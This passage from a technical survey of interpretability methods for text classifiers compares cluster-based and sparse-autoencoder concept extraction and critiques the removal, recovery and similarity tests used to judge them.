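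|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster is related to the input | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| The cluster helps in understanding the prediction | 27 | 17 | 44 |
| The written explanation helps | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| The written explanation describes the cluster accurately | 17 | 5 | 22 |

ChatGPT's text helped with only one of the 22 wrong predictions, the cases where an explanation would be most useful. It usually stated that the input and the cluster were unrelated. Fewer than half of the texts described the cluster accurately. Yu and colleagues had not told ChatGPT which label the model predicted. When they did, it produced an explanation connecting the review, the cluster and the label whether or not the label was correct. Including the label would make the explanations more plausible but not more faithful.

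The clusters themselves did much better, but the annotators knew the prediction and only reported whether the cluster helped them understand it. They did not have to predict anything, so the study does not measure simulatability.

In another comparison, four annotators ranked LACOAT against integrated gradients alone and COCKATIEL, another concept-based method, on 100 examples. They ranked LACOAT equal to or above both in 89% of the examples. However, they saw LACOAT explanations from three layers but only one layer for each of the other methods, so some of the preference may come from the extra information.

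### Subtracting the cluster

To test whether the classifier uses the clusters, Yu and colleagues averaged the training hidden states in the relevant cluster, subtracted this average from the classification token's last hidden state, and reran the classification head on the result. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. The table shows the results for RoBERTa on film reviews, online comments and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). The last column gives the share of last-layer clusters in which more than 90% of members come from texts of one class.

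| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after subtraction (%) | Labels flipped (%) | Flipped by random vectors (%) | Single-class clusters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31 | 55.91 | 43.98 | 0.14 | 95 |
| Toxicity | 91.55 | 51.78 | 46.44 | 0.13 | 99 |
| Inference | 87.69 | 82.08 | 8.83 | 0.55 | 82 |

The random control is fair in one respect, because it has the same length as the cluster average and subtracting either one moves the hidden state the same distance. Projecting out the two directions would not guarantee this. The size of the change therefore cannot explain the difference on sentiment, so the direction of the cluster average matters. Yu and colleagues conclude that the cluster plays a crucial role in the decision.

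### A finer reason, or just the label?

The last column of the table suggests another interpretation. If nearly every cluster contains only one class, a cluster's average hidden state encodes both the label and any finer theme. Subtracting that average may change the prediction simply because it removes the label information.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, one for the label and one for the theme, and the head outputs "positive" whenever the label entry is above zero, regardless of the theme. A cluster of reviews praising the acting has the average (3, 1), and a cluster praising the music has the average (3, −1). Two positive reviews in the acting cluster have the hidden states (3.4, 0.9) and (2.8, 1.2). Subtracting their cluster's average leaves label entries of 0.4 and −0.2, so one label flips. Subtracting the music cluster's average leaves the same label entries. A random vector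 of the same length in RoBERTa's 768 dimensions would typically change the label entry by only about 0.1. The experiment would therefore produce many flips with cluster averages and few with random vectors, even though the theme has no effect on the prediction.

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into a classifier, seems to create this overlap between clusters and labels. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its words came from positive sentences. BERT and two related models had no positive or negative clusters before fine-tuning. Afterwards such clusters appeared in the upper layers, while clusters based on parts of speech largely disappeared from them. In RoBERTa, Yu and colleagues' counts show a sharp change around layers 8 and 9:

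| RoBERTa layer | Negative clusters | Positive clusters | Mixed clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 | 355 |
| 6 | 45 | 1 | 354 |
| 8 | 116 | 25 | 259 |
| 9 | 226 | 126 | 48 |
| 12 | 254 | 126 | 20 |

Durrani and colleagues also added words from the positive and negative clusters to the start of sentences with the opposite prediction, which flipped 41% to 45% of BERT's sentiment labels. This is good evidence that the classifier reacts to individual words, but words with strong sentiment might have the same effect whichever cluster they belonged to.

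A later paper, *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), provides further evidence for the label interpretation. Yu, Garg and colleagues compared LACOAT's clustering with two other ways of forming clusters. They removed the cluster's direction by projection and measured how much the classifier's confidence changed. The last column below, which is calculated rather than taken from the paper, shows how far confidence would fall if a completely certain classifier became undecided between all the labels.

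| Task (RoBERTa) | Labels | LACOAT clusters | K-means clusters | Vector-quantised clusters | From certain to undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 0.484 | 0.499 | 0.493 | 0.50 |
| Toxic comments | 2 | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.466 | 0.50 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.722 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.75 |

The three methods form different clusters but have almost the same effect, which is close to that of removing the label completely. If the classifier depended on finer themes, the choice of clusters should matter more. The flip rates on film reviews varied more, from 35.0% to 48.2%, but small traces of label information can decide the prediction when the classifier is nearly undecided.

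The inference results fit this interpretation less well. Although 82% of RoBERTa's clusters belong to a single class, subtracting one flips only 8.83% of labels. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread over several clusters. Alternatively, the cluster averages may contain too little of the label to cancel it. In the two-entry example, subtracting 3 from a label entry of 5 would not change the prediction.

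BERT is a more extreme case. It reaches 84% accuracy on inference, so the head must be able to predict the label from the last layer, but no class dominates any of the 400 clusters in that layer. Clustering reflects the largest differences between hidden states, and the difference that determines the label may be small.

A better control would subtract the average of a different cluster of the same class, such as the music cluster for a positive review in the acting cluster. If this flipped as many labels as subtracting the acting cluster's average, the effect would come from what the clusters share, most likely the class itself. If it flipped far fewer, the acting cluster would contain something more specific that the classifier uses.

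Researchers could also subtract the average of all positive reviews from the acting cluster's average and remove only the difference. In the two-entry example, if the clusters are the same size, the difference is (0, 1), and removing it changes nothing. Researchers should record changes in the scores as well as flips, since a theme may contribute to a decision without determining it.

### Learning the clusters with a codebook

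LACOAT's clustering compares every pair of hidden states, so its memory use grows with the square of their number. The 2026 paper's method, vector-quantised latent concepts (VQLC), avoids these comparisons. An encoder slightly transforms each hidden state and replaces it with the nearest of 400 vectors in a learned list, called a codebook. A decoder approximately reconstructs the original hidden state from that codebook vector. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error and moves each codebook vector towards the average of the encoded states assigned to it. Hidden states assigned to the same codebook vector form one concept.

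On film reviews with a small Qwen model, LACOAT's clustering needed 229 GB of memory for 200,000 hidden states and failed on larger sets. VQLC processed 500,000 in nine minutes with about 2.5 GB. K-means took seven minutes but needed 17.5 GB.

VQLC's advantage in explaining predictions is less clear. In RoBERTa, removing VQLC's concepts changed confidence about as much as removing the other methods' concepts. In two larger models that classified texts from a prompt, without fine-tuning, VQLC produced the largest change in five of six comparisons, but the effects were much smaller than in RoBERTa. On film reviews, confidence changed by 0.060 in Llama 2 and 0.090 in Qwen with VQLC, compared with 0.041 and 0.063 with LACOAT.

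Yu, Garg and colleagues used three language models as judges instead of people. Each judge saw a text and its predicted label, and ranked the concepts from all three methods by how well they explained the prediction. VQLC had the best average rank in eight of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The judges had no access to the classifier's hidden states, so their rankings measure plausibility, meaning how well a concept matches the text and label.

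In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a related method that learns concepts from two layers at once. It uses codebook vectors from a lower layer to rebuild the hidden states of a higher one. They report that people recovered the model's predictions from the method's concept displays with 78% accuracy, compared with 54% for clustering.

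Garg and colleagues' removal experiment shows that a larger drop in accuracy is not always better evidence of faithful concepts. They removed concept directions from RoBERTa's hidden states and tested a sentiment probe on the result. Its accuracy fell to 62.7% with LACOAT-style clusters and to 5.9% with their own concepts. They interpret lower accuracy as a sign of more faithful concepts. But with only two labels, swapping the probe's answers in the 5.9% case would make it right about 94% of the time, so the removal has reversed the label in the hidden states, not erased it.

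Projection can do this when all hidden states share a large common component. Suppose a positive review has the hidden state (10, 1) and the concept vector is (10, 2), where the first number is the common component and the second is the label. Removing the concept's direction from the hidden state leaves about (0.2, −0.96). This subtracts almost the whole concept vector to cancel the common component, and so removes nearly twice as much of the label as the review had.

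### Clusters of program code

Clusters of individual tokens may be more useful, because they can show how the model interprets an ambiguous token. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) applies LACOAT's approach to a classifier that identifies the programming language of a piece of code. Integrated gradients may highlight the symbol "<", which can be a comparison sign or part of the tag that opens a PHP program. If its cluster contains other comparison signs, the model probably represents it as one of them, but if the cluster contains PHP tags, the symbol is a good clue to the language.

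Three annotators with programming experience judged whether the highlighted token alone explained the prediction, and whether the cluster helped. The token was enough in 24.3% of cases, the cluster helped in a further 37.0%, and neither explained the remaining 38.7%. As in the LACOAT study, the annotators knew the prediction. They also saw a language model's description of the cluster, which may account for some of the 37.0%.

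Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the clusters changed when a program was edited without changing what it does. They scored the change as 1 minus the average overlap between the clusters before and after an edit, where overlap is the number of shared members divided by the number of members in either cluster. A score of 0 means nothing changed. The average score was 0.288, with about 0.33 for renaming variables and up to 0.47 for structural edits such as reordering statements. An explanation based on these clusters could therefore change noticeably even when the program's behavior doesn't. The approach worked less well for detecting code that would not compile, because integrated gradients gave unstable results on that task.

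## Twenty concepts per classifier: five extraction methods compared

Clustering puts each hidden state into one group, even though a review can praise the acting and criticise the plot. Methods that split a hidden state into a weighted sum of directions can record both opinions. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues compared five such methods, including their own, ClassifSAE, in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. They used each method to extract 20 concepts from seven language models on four classification tasks.

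Kůr and colleagues describe such methods as concept autoencoders, whose code is the list of concept activations. The five methods differ mainly in their training objectives.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder computes

z = σ(Eh + a),
ĥ = Dz + b,

where h is the hidden state, z the list of activations and ĥ the rebuilt hidden state. Training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors a and b. Each column of D is a direction, so ĥ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Le Bail and colleagues used twice as many directions as the hidden state has entries, which makes 1,536 for BERT.

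With more directions than dimensions, many sets of weights rebuild the same hidden state. The top-k function σ narrows the choice by keeping the k largest values and setting the rest to zero. If Eh + a is (2.1, 0.3, 1.4, −0.2, 0.9) and k is 2, the activations are (2.1, 0, 1.4, 0, 0), and the decoder computes 2.1d₁ + 1.4d₃ + b. Le Bail and colleagues set k to 10.

Training minimises the reconstruction error

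‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average hidden state in the current batch of texts. The error is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a decoder that always outputs the average. An extra term revives directions that have stopped being active for any text. Neither term depends on the classifier's labels, so a direction can be useful for rebuilding and irrelevant to sentiment. A second training run may also find different directions.

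### What ClassifSAE adds

ClassifSAE trains on one hidden state per text, taken from the classification token in BERT and from the token just before the label in models that process text from left to right. It makes two additions to the sparse autoencoder.

The first is a small linear classifier that trains together with the autoencoder and receives only a chosen subset of the activations. It learns to predict the label the language model gave, whether or not that label was correct. This pushes information about the label into the subset and leaves the other activations to help with reconstruction. After training, Le Bail and colleagues keep only the subset as concepts and set the other activations to zero.

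The second addition is a penalty on concepts that are active in too many texts. The datasets are small, so the autoencoder is trained on each text many times, and some of its concepts become active in a large share of them. The penalty's target is for each concept to be active in at most 10% of texts. In a batch of 500 texts, it excludes each concept's 50 strongest activations and adds up the rest. A concept active in 52 texts, with values of 0.4 and 0.1 in the two weakest, would add 0.5 to the penalty.

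The full training loss is

0.01 × (autoencoder loss) + 1 × (label error) + 0.01 × (activity penalty).

Le Bail and colleagues tested the additions separately on a news classifier. The joint classifier mainly increased the effect of removing a concept, and the penalty mainly made the texts that activate a concept more alike.

### The other methods

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent and not normally distributed. The second condition matters because independent normal variables of equal variance stay independent when rotated, as z₁ and z₂ did in the example of acting and plot. ICA uses neither labels nor predictions. It does not set activations to zero, so all 20 components are active in every text.

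*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConceptSHAP. The method scores a text on each concept by a dot product and sets scores below a threshold to zero. A two-layer network then reconstructs a hidden state from the scores. Training rewards reconstructed states that lead the classifier to the right label, and concepts that are close to actual training texts and different from each other.

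The method is named after the Shapley values it uses to rank concepts. A concept's Shapley value is its average contribution to the completeness score over all orders in which the concepts could be added. Suppose concept A alone gives a score of 0.6, B alone gives 0.5 and both together give 0.9. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. B's value is 0.4, and the two values add up to 0.9.

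On IMDB, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness score of 0.97. One contained phrases with words such as "worst" and "awful", and another contained weaker negative phrases with "not" and "doesn't". Adding five phrases from the first to the end of every test review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases from the second lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second had the higher Shapley value, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect it helps with mildly negative reviews that the first concept misses. A concept can therefore have a strong effect when inserted but add less to the classifier's accuracy than a concept with a weaker effect.

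In *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended ConceptSHAP to find concepts that affect the output. Their method, HI-Concept, adds two training goals. One is to keep the rebuilt hidden state close to the original, and the other is to maximize the change in the classifier's output when randomly chosen concepts are set to zero.

The fifth method is a plain sparse autoencoder with the top-k rule. Le Bail and colleagues trained it without labels, then used a logistic regression to choose the activations that best predicted the label.

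A related method, COCKATIEL, was not part of the comparison. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, collect the hidden states of many excerpts from texts with the same predicted label in a matrix A, one row per excerpt, and approximate it as

A ≈ UWᵀ,

where U and W contain no negative numbers. Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U states how much of each concept an excerpt contains. Since concepts can only be added, one cannot cancel another while rebuilding a hidden state. This requires hidden states without negative entries, so Jourdan and colleagues added a step to RoBERTa's prediction head that sets negative values to zero, and fine-tuned the model with it.

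COCKATIEL ranks concepts by total Sobol indices. It multiplies the concept activations by random numbers and measures what share of the output's variance comes from each concept, including its interactions with others. If the output is 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are independent random multipliers with equal variance, the indices are 9/10 and 1/10. To find which words activate a concept, COCKATIEL masks words one at a time and records how far the concept's activation falls.

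Jourdan and colleagues also checked concepts against human annotations. They trained a classifier on the overall ratings of beer reviews, then looked for concepts that matched passages annotated as about appearance, aroma, palate or taste. With 20 concepts, the best match for appearance had an F1 score of 69.4 out of 100, and the best match for palate scored 32.4. (F1 combines the share of text marked by a concept that is in the annotated passages with the share of annotated text that the concept marks.) They used the same annotations to pick the best matches, which raises the scores. They also note that this check does not measure how important a concept is to the classifier.

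### The comparison

Le Bail and colleagues used news topics (AG News, four labels), film reviews (IMDB, two), offensive tweets (two) and tweet sentiment (three). Their models ranged from BERT, with 110 million weights, to Llama 3.1 Instruct, with eight billion. They measured four things:

- Recovery accuracy is the share of labels that survive rebuilding the hidden state from the concepts.
- The conditional label-flip rate compares the label from the rebuilt state with the label after one concept's activation is set to zero. It counts only texts in which that concept was active, and then averages over the concepts.
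- The activation rate is the share of texts in which a concept is active.
- Text similarity is the average similarity between texts that activate the same concept, according to a separate sentence encoder (a network that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning). A score of 0 means that they are as alike as two random texts from the dataset, and 1 means one standard deviation more alike.

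The table gives averages over the four tasks. For the columns marked "all", we also averaged the published figures over the seven models.

| Method | Recovery accuracy, all (%) | Labels flipped, BERT (%) | Labels flipped, Llama (%) | Labels flipped, all (%) | Activation rate, all (%) | Text similarity, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2 | 2.48 | 3.74 | 3.1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8 | 6.63 | 2.38 | 3.4 | 31.9 | 0.28 |
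| HI-Concept | 99.2 | 29.66 | 7.30 | 21.0 | 50.5 | 0.12 |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 94.9 | 2.04 | 16.03 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 0.19 |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9 | 9.86 | 17.56 | 13.4 | 9.3 | 0.41 |

HI-Concept flips more labels than ClassifSAE in all seven models except Llama. ClassifSAE's concepts are active in 8% to 10% of texts, depending on the model, and HI-Concept's in 39% to 62%. With 20 concepts, that makes about two active concepts per text for ClassifSAE and about ten for HI-Concept, so ClassifSAE's explanations are much easier to read. Both methods average more than 95% recovery accuracy in every model.

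ClassifSAE was also the fastest to train of the three methods that learn from the model's predictions. On news with Llama, it took 14 minutes, compared with 46 for ConceptSHAP and 84 for HI-Concept, because during training it uses the small classifier instead of running the language model's later layers.

The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. On BERT, where HI-Concept has a threefold lead overall, its concepts flipped only 1.66% of labels for offensive tweets, compared with 10.34% for ClassifSAE. On film reviews, HI-Concept flipped 59.33% of labels in GPT-J but 0.48% in Llama, while ClassifSAE flipped 2.05% and 22.26%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it isn't clear how much of this variation would recur in a second run.

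### Why only active texts count

Suppose "praise for the soundtrack" is active in 100 of 10,000 reviews, and removing it flips the labels of 40 of them. Its flip rate is 0.4% over all the reviews and 40% over those in which it is active. A second concept is active in every review, and removing it flips 200 labels, or 2%. The second concept looks five times as important over the whole dataset, but the first is much more likely to explain why a review that praises the soundtrack was labelled "positive".

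Averaging over all texts would therefore penalise a method for finding specific concepts. Medical researchers make the same distinction in causal inference when they separate a treatment's average effect on a whole population from its effect on the people who received it.

The conditional rate is also biased. Raising the threshold at which a concept counts as active keeps only the texts where the concept is strongest, which tends to raise the rate even though the concept's direction hasn't changed. ICA's rate tends to be too low because it averages over many texts in which a component is close to zero. The rate also gives a concept active in 20 texts as much weight as one active in 2,000.

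Multiplying each task's conditional rate by its activation rate gives a rough estimate of the share of labels a typical concept flips over the whole dataset. On BERT, this is about 11% for HI-Concept and 1% for ClassifSAE. On Llama, it is about 4% and 2%, so ClassifSAE leads there only when the rate is limited to active texts.

### Why high recovery accuracy proves little

On IMDB, ICA recovered between 97.2% and 99.98% of the labels, depending on the model. Yet removing one of its components flipped less than 4% of labels, and the reviews it grouped together were hardly more alike than random ones. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues recovered 99.99% of a small transformer's labels on AG News with ten principal components, but removing one changed that figure by an average of only 0.03 percentage points.

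With two labels, the classifier's prediction depends only on the sign of the positive-minus-negative score. If the head is linear, one direction determines that score. A method could find this direction, name it "positive", add 19 meaningless directions and recover every label. A method can therefore have high recovery accuracy without explaining how the classifier arrived at the label.

Unequal classes make the test even easier. If a classifier labels 70% of tweets "not offensive", a decoder that always leads it to that label scores 70%. The choice of layer also affects recovery accuracy. Le Bail and colleagues took hidden states from near the end of each model, where most of the classification is already done. When they applied ClassifSAE to earlier layers of two models, recovery accuracy generally fell.

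Recovery accuracy separates the methods better when there are more labels and they are harder to tell apart. On tweets with three sentiment labels, it ranged in Llama from 70.5% for the plain sparse autoencoder to 95.6% for HI-Concept. A low score matters in any case, because if concepts cannot reproduce a classifier's labels, we learn little about the classifier by removing them. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests on a news classifier based on an earlier Llama model, HI-Concept's concepts had about ten times the effect of ConceptSHAP's, but ConceptSHAP had recovered only 17% of that classifier's labels.

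### The decoder can produce the effect

HI-Concept's training directly rewards high flip rates, which makes its high rates less convincing. In both HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP, a two-layer network between the concepts and the classifier determines what happens when a concept is missing.

Take two invented concepts, a and b, which are both 1 for every positive review and 0 for every negative one. The classifier reads one entry of the hidden state, which is +2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones. Two possible decoders for this entry are

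4 × max(0, a + b − 1) − 2 and
4 × min(1, a + b) − 2.

Both decoders output exactly +2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones, so both have 100% recovery accuracy. Setting a to zero in a positive review makes the first decoder output −2, which flips the label, while the second still outputs +2. The flip rate for positive reviews is therefore 100% with the first decoder and 0% with the second, although the concepts and the classifier are the same.

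HI-Concept trains both its concepts and its decoder so that removing a concept has a larger effect, which favours decoders like the first. Zhao and colleagues report that on BERT this training raised the average change in recovery accuracy from 2.95 to 10.54 points, while recovery accuracy with all the concepts in place stayed at 99.9%. The training may have produced better concepts or a more sensitive decoder, and we cannot tell which from this experiment.

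Another of their experiments suggests that the decoder is the cause. They started with all ten concepts switched off and added them back in order of importance. With the language model T5 on AG News, HI-Concept's first five concepts recovered none of the labels, six recovered 49.7% and seven recovered 99.5%. Random guessing among four topics would recover about a quarter of them. With most concepts missing, the decoder probably produced hidden states unlike any that T5 normally computes. A better test would subtract a concept's direction from the original hidden state without using the decoder.

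### Supervision can shape the concepts

The sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because their decoders are linear, so removing a concept always subtracts its activation times its direction. The doubt about ClassifSAE concerns its joint classifier, which rewards any activation that helps predict the model's label.

Suppose horror films get worse reviews than other films, and the language model classifies reviews using only their opinion words. Its hidden state may still contain the genre. A "horror film" concept would help the small classifier predict the label, so training may put it in the subset even though the model never used the genre. The removal test should reveal this, but it can fail. The decoder learns a direction that helps reconstruct the hidden states of horror reviews, and because these reviews are more often negative, the direction may include some information about the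 label. Subtracting it could flip predictions for that reason alone, as with the single-class clusters in LACOAT.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise a broader form of this objection in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. They argue that no method applied to a finished model can guarantee that the model uses the extracted concepts, because the concepts played no part in its training. Removal tests are meant to show whether the model uses them, so the objection holds only to the extent that those tests are in doubt.

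The plain sparse autoencoder provides a partial check on the role of supervision, since it used labels only to choose among directions it had already learned. On Llama it flipped 16.03% of labels, nearly as many as ClassifSAE, so directions with a large effect can be learned there without labels. On BERT it flipped 2.04%, compared with 9.86% for ClassifSAE. ClassifSAE's joint classifier may have helped it find concepts in BERT that the plain autoencoder missed, or it may have mixed more of the label into each direction.

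There is some evidence that ClassifSAE's concepts are more than copies of the label. Le Bail and colleagues assigned each concept to the class in which it was most active, then removed growing shares of each class's concepts from a news classifier. Accuracy fell steadily. With the plain sparse autoencoder, accuracy fell less at first and dropped as far as with ClassifSAE only when they had removed all of a class's concepts, which suggests that the plain autoencoder's concepts duplicated each other.

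### Similar texts are not always a clear concept

The sentence encoder supplied the similarity scores in this comparison, and no human judged the concepts. Le Bail and colleagues chose this measure because human ratings are hard to reproduce and ratings by language models depend on the prompt. GPT-4 named the concepts shown as examples by producing two keywords, such as "Cybersecurity-Spam", from the 20 texts that activated each concept most strongly.

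The measure suits news, where texts about the same subject use similar words, but it barely separates the methods on film reviews. On IMDB, the average similarity before standardising was between 0.29 and 0.32 for all five methods in all seven models. The paper states that ClassifSAE scored highest for every model and task, but its IMDB figures contradict this. On BERT, for example, ClassifSAE scored 0.3045, HI-Concept 0.3068 and the plain sparse autoencoder 0.3096. Whole reviews of about 230 words cover many subjects, and a sentence encoder may place praise and criticism of the same actor close together.

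Another limitation is that the measure can show whether the texts that activate a concept resemble each other, but not whether the concept misses other texts that its name describes. A "praise for acting" concept that missed most such praise could still score well.

Sun and colleagues tested two of the methods with human participants. They showed participants four texts, three of them from the same concept, and asked which one did not belong. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For film reviews, participants chose correctly 83.3% of the time with COCKATIEL's concepts and 63.3% with ConceptSHAP's. For tweets, the rate was 85% with both methods. These rates show that people can often see what a concept's texts have in common, but the test did not measure whether the classifier uses the concept.

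### One complaint, followed to the label

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented review that calls a film "a hot mess" and complains about the acting and the directing. The classifier assigns a 90% probability to the review being negative. Removing a "directing" concept lowers this to 60%, while removing a "weather" concept, which is active because of the word "hot", leaves it at 90%.

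The directing concept is easier to follow through a sparse autoencoder using scores instead of probabilities. A 90% probability of the negative label corresponds to a negative-minus-positive score of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, and 60% corresponds to 0.4, so the concept contributes the difference, 1.8. If its activation is 2.0, each unit of activation adds 0.9 to the score.

1. The encoder computes 2.0 for "directing". This is among the k largest values, so the top-k rule keeps it.
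2. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state, and the classifier's score for the rebuilt state should again be about 2.2, not just above zero.
3. Setting the activation to zero subtracts 2.0 times the concept's direction. The score falls to 0.4, and the label is still "negative".
4. Masking the words about the directing should lower the activation. If masking "hot" lowers it more, the concept has the wrong name.

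This removal counts as no effect in the label-flip rate, although it cut the probability by 30 points. Le Bail and colleagues also computed the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities, which is 0.3 here. In a borderline review with a score of 1.0, removing the same activation would lower the score to −0.8 and flip the label. For the original review, "negative because of the directing" is only partly right, because the complaint about directing supplied most of the margin but the review would have been classified as negative without it.

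Checking the name takes more than one review. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for this check. For each concept, the tool shows text snippets that activate the concept, a table of the classifier's right and wrong answers on those texts, and a plot of the predicted probabilities against the concept's activation. Users can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the concept. The plot shows only that the activation and the prediction vary together, so it cannot replace step 3.

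Le Bail and colleagues use ClassifSAE to trace one of Pythia-1B's mistakes. The model classified a news item about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as world news instead of sport. Three concepts were active, two associated with sport and one with world news. Using integrated gradients, they linked the world-news concept's high activation to the letters "AFP", the name of a news agency, which appeared twice in the text. They conclude that this concept led to the wrong label. That is plausible and easy to test, but they do not report what the model predicted with the concept removed or with "AFP" deleted from the text.

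## Are sparse-autoencoder features stable, and do they beat simple baselines?

ClassifSAE learns a new set of concepts for each classifier. More often, researchers train one large sparse autoencoder on a language model's hidden states for general text and reuse it for many tasks. Such an autoencoder learns tens of thousands of directions or more, usually called features. If these features match the concepts the model uses, a few of them should be enough to classify texts well. Two studies from 2025 tested this by training new classifiers on feature activations and reached opposite conclusions.

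### Two verdicts

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They summed each feature's activation over all the tokens of a text, set sums above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained a logistic regression on the result. These classifiers reached a macro F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class) above 0.8. The researchers report that the classifiers beat others based on word counts and on hidden states.

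In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected features to help most where ordinary probes struggle, such as when training examples are scarce or many labels are wrong. They also used Gemma Scope, but their set-up differed in most other respects.

| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Toxicity in five languages, unsafe prompts, customer requests and others | 113 yes-or-no tasks, including film and product reviews |
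| Tokens the features come from | All | The last one |
| Features used | All, as 0 or 1 | The 16 or 128 that differ most between the classes |
| Competing classifiers | Word counts; logistic regression on the last token's hidden state | Five kinds of classifier on the last token's hidden state |
| Measure | Macro F1 | AUC |

To avoid picking winners by luck, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best AUC for each task on one set of texts and measured its AUC on another. They did this once with only the five baselines to choose from and once with the feature-based classifiers added. With plenty of balanced training data, they selected a feature-based classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these classifiers slightly lowered the average AUC. Adding them also did not improve the average AUC when the training data was cut to as few as two examples or one class was made rare.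 For tests with corrupted labels or a different kind of test text, they compared a feature-based classifier directly with logistic regression on the hidden state, and logistic regression did better on average.

### Where the disagreement comes from

One reason is that Gallifant and colleagues gave their feature-based classifiers information from the whole text, while the hidden-state baseline received only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that feature-based classifiers won in 2.2% of tasks when both they and the baselines used the last token. Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%. But when the baselines could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

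In Gallifant and colleagues' detailed results, features also have a smaller advantage over hidden states than their summary suggests. In an experiment that varied the amount of training data, features scored 0.85 to 0.90 and hidden states 0.80 to 0.85. But they also compared the two at the same layers on the multilingual toxicity task, in 12 combinations of model, layer and test set. Features scored higher in seven, hidden states scored higher in four, and one was a tie. The average difference was less than 0.001, and the largest in either direction was 0.014.

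The number of features may matter too. On the toxicity task, Gallifant and colleagues got their best scores with the full set, although selections of 10 to 50 features did better on average. They suggest that the choice of features and the task may explain why their findings differ from Kantamneni and colleagues'. The conversion to 0 and 1 probably doesn't explain the difference, since it made Kantamneni and colleagues' results worse.

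Using every feature also makes a decision harder to explain. Gallifant and colleagues chose autoencoders with about 100 active features per token, so even a short review could activate several hundred.

Neither study settles whether features can explain an existing classifier's decisions, because both trained new classifiers. A high score, like a successful probe, does not show that Gemma uses the features when it labels a text itself, and a feature that loses to a probe could still be part of the model's reasoning. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true concepts might give a classifier only a mild advantage.

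### A second training run finds different features

If the features belong to the model, retraining the autoencoder should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each feature from one run with a feature from the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

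By this definition, two runs on the small model Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Runs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When Pythia-160M had nine runs, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. In one run, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The feature matched to it in the other run responded to fragments of longer words, often in other languages. A clear description therefore doesn't indicate that a feature will appear in another run.

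How much the features differ between seeds depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than those with the top-k rule, and smaller ones were more stable than larger ones. Earlier studies of small L1-trained autoencoders had found more than 90% of features in both runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that all its autoencoders started from the same seed, so the collection cannot be used to measure how much its features depend on the seed.

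Good performance does not guarantee stability either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one autoencoder design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet autoencoders trained on the smallest dataset rebuilt hidden states almost as well as the one trained on the full dataset, and their single features predicted concepts about as well.

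An invented example shows what this means for a single decision. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state records praise for acting and the second records the name of a film star. A review that praises a star has the hidden state (2, 2). The classifier computes 0.6 times the first entry minus 0.5, which gives +0.7, so the label is "positive". Two training runs produce two dictionaries, meaning two sets of directions:

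- Dictionary A has (1, 0), named "praise for acting", and (0, 1), named "film star". It rebuilds the hidden state as 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1).
- Dictionary B has (1, 0), named "praise for acting", and (1, 1), named "praise for a film star". It rebuilds the hidden state as 2 × (1, 1), with "praise for acting" inactive.

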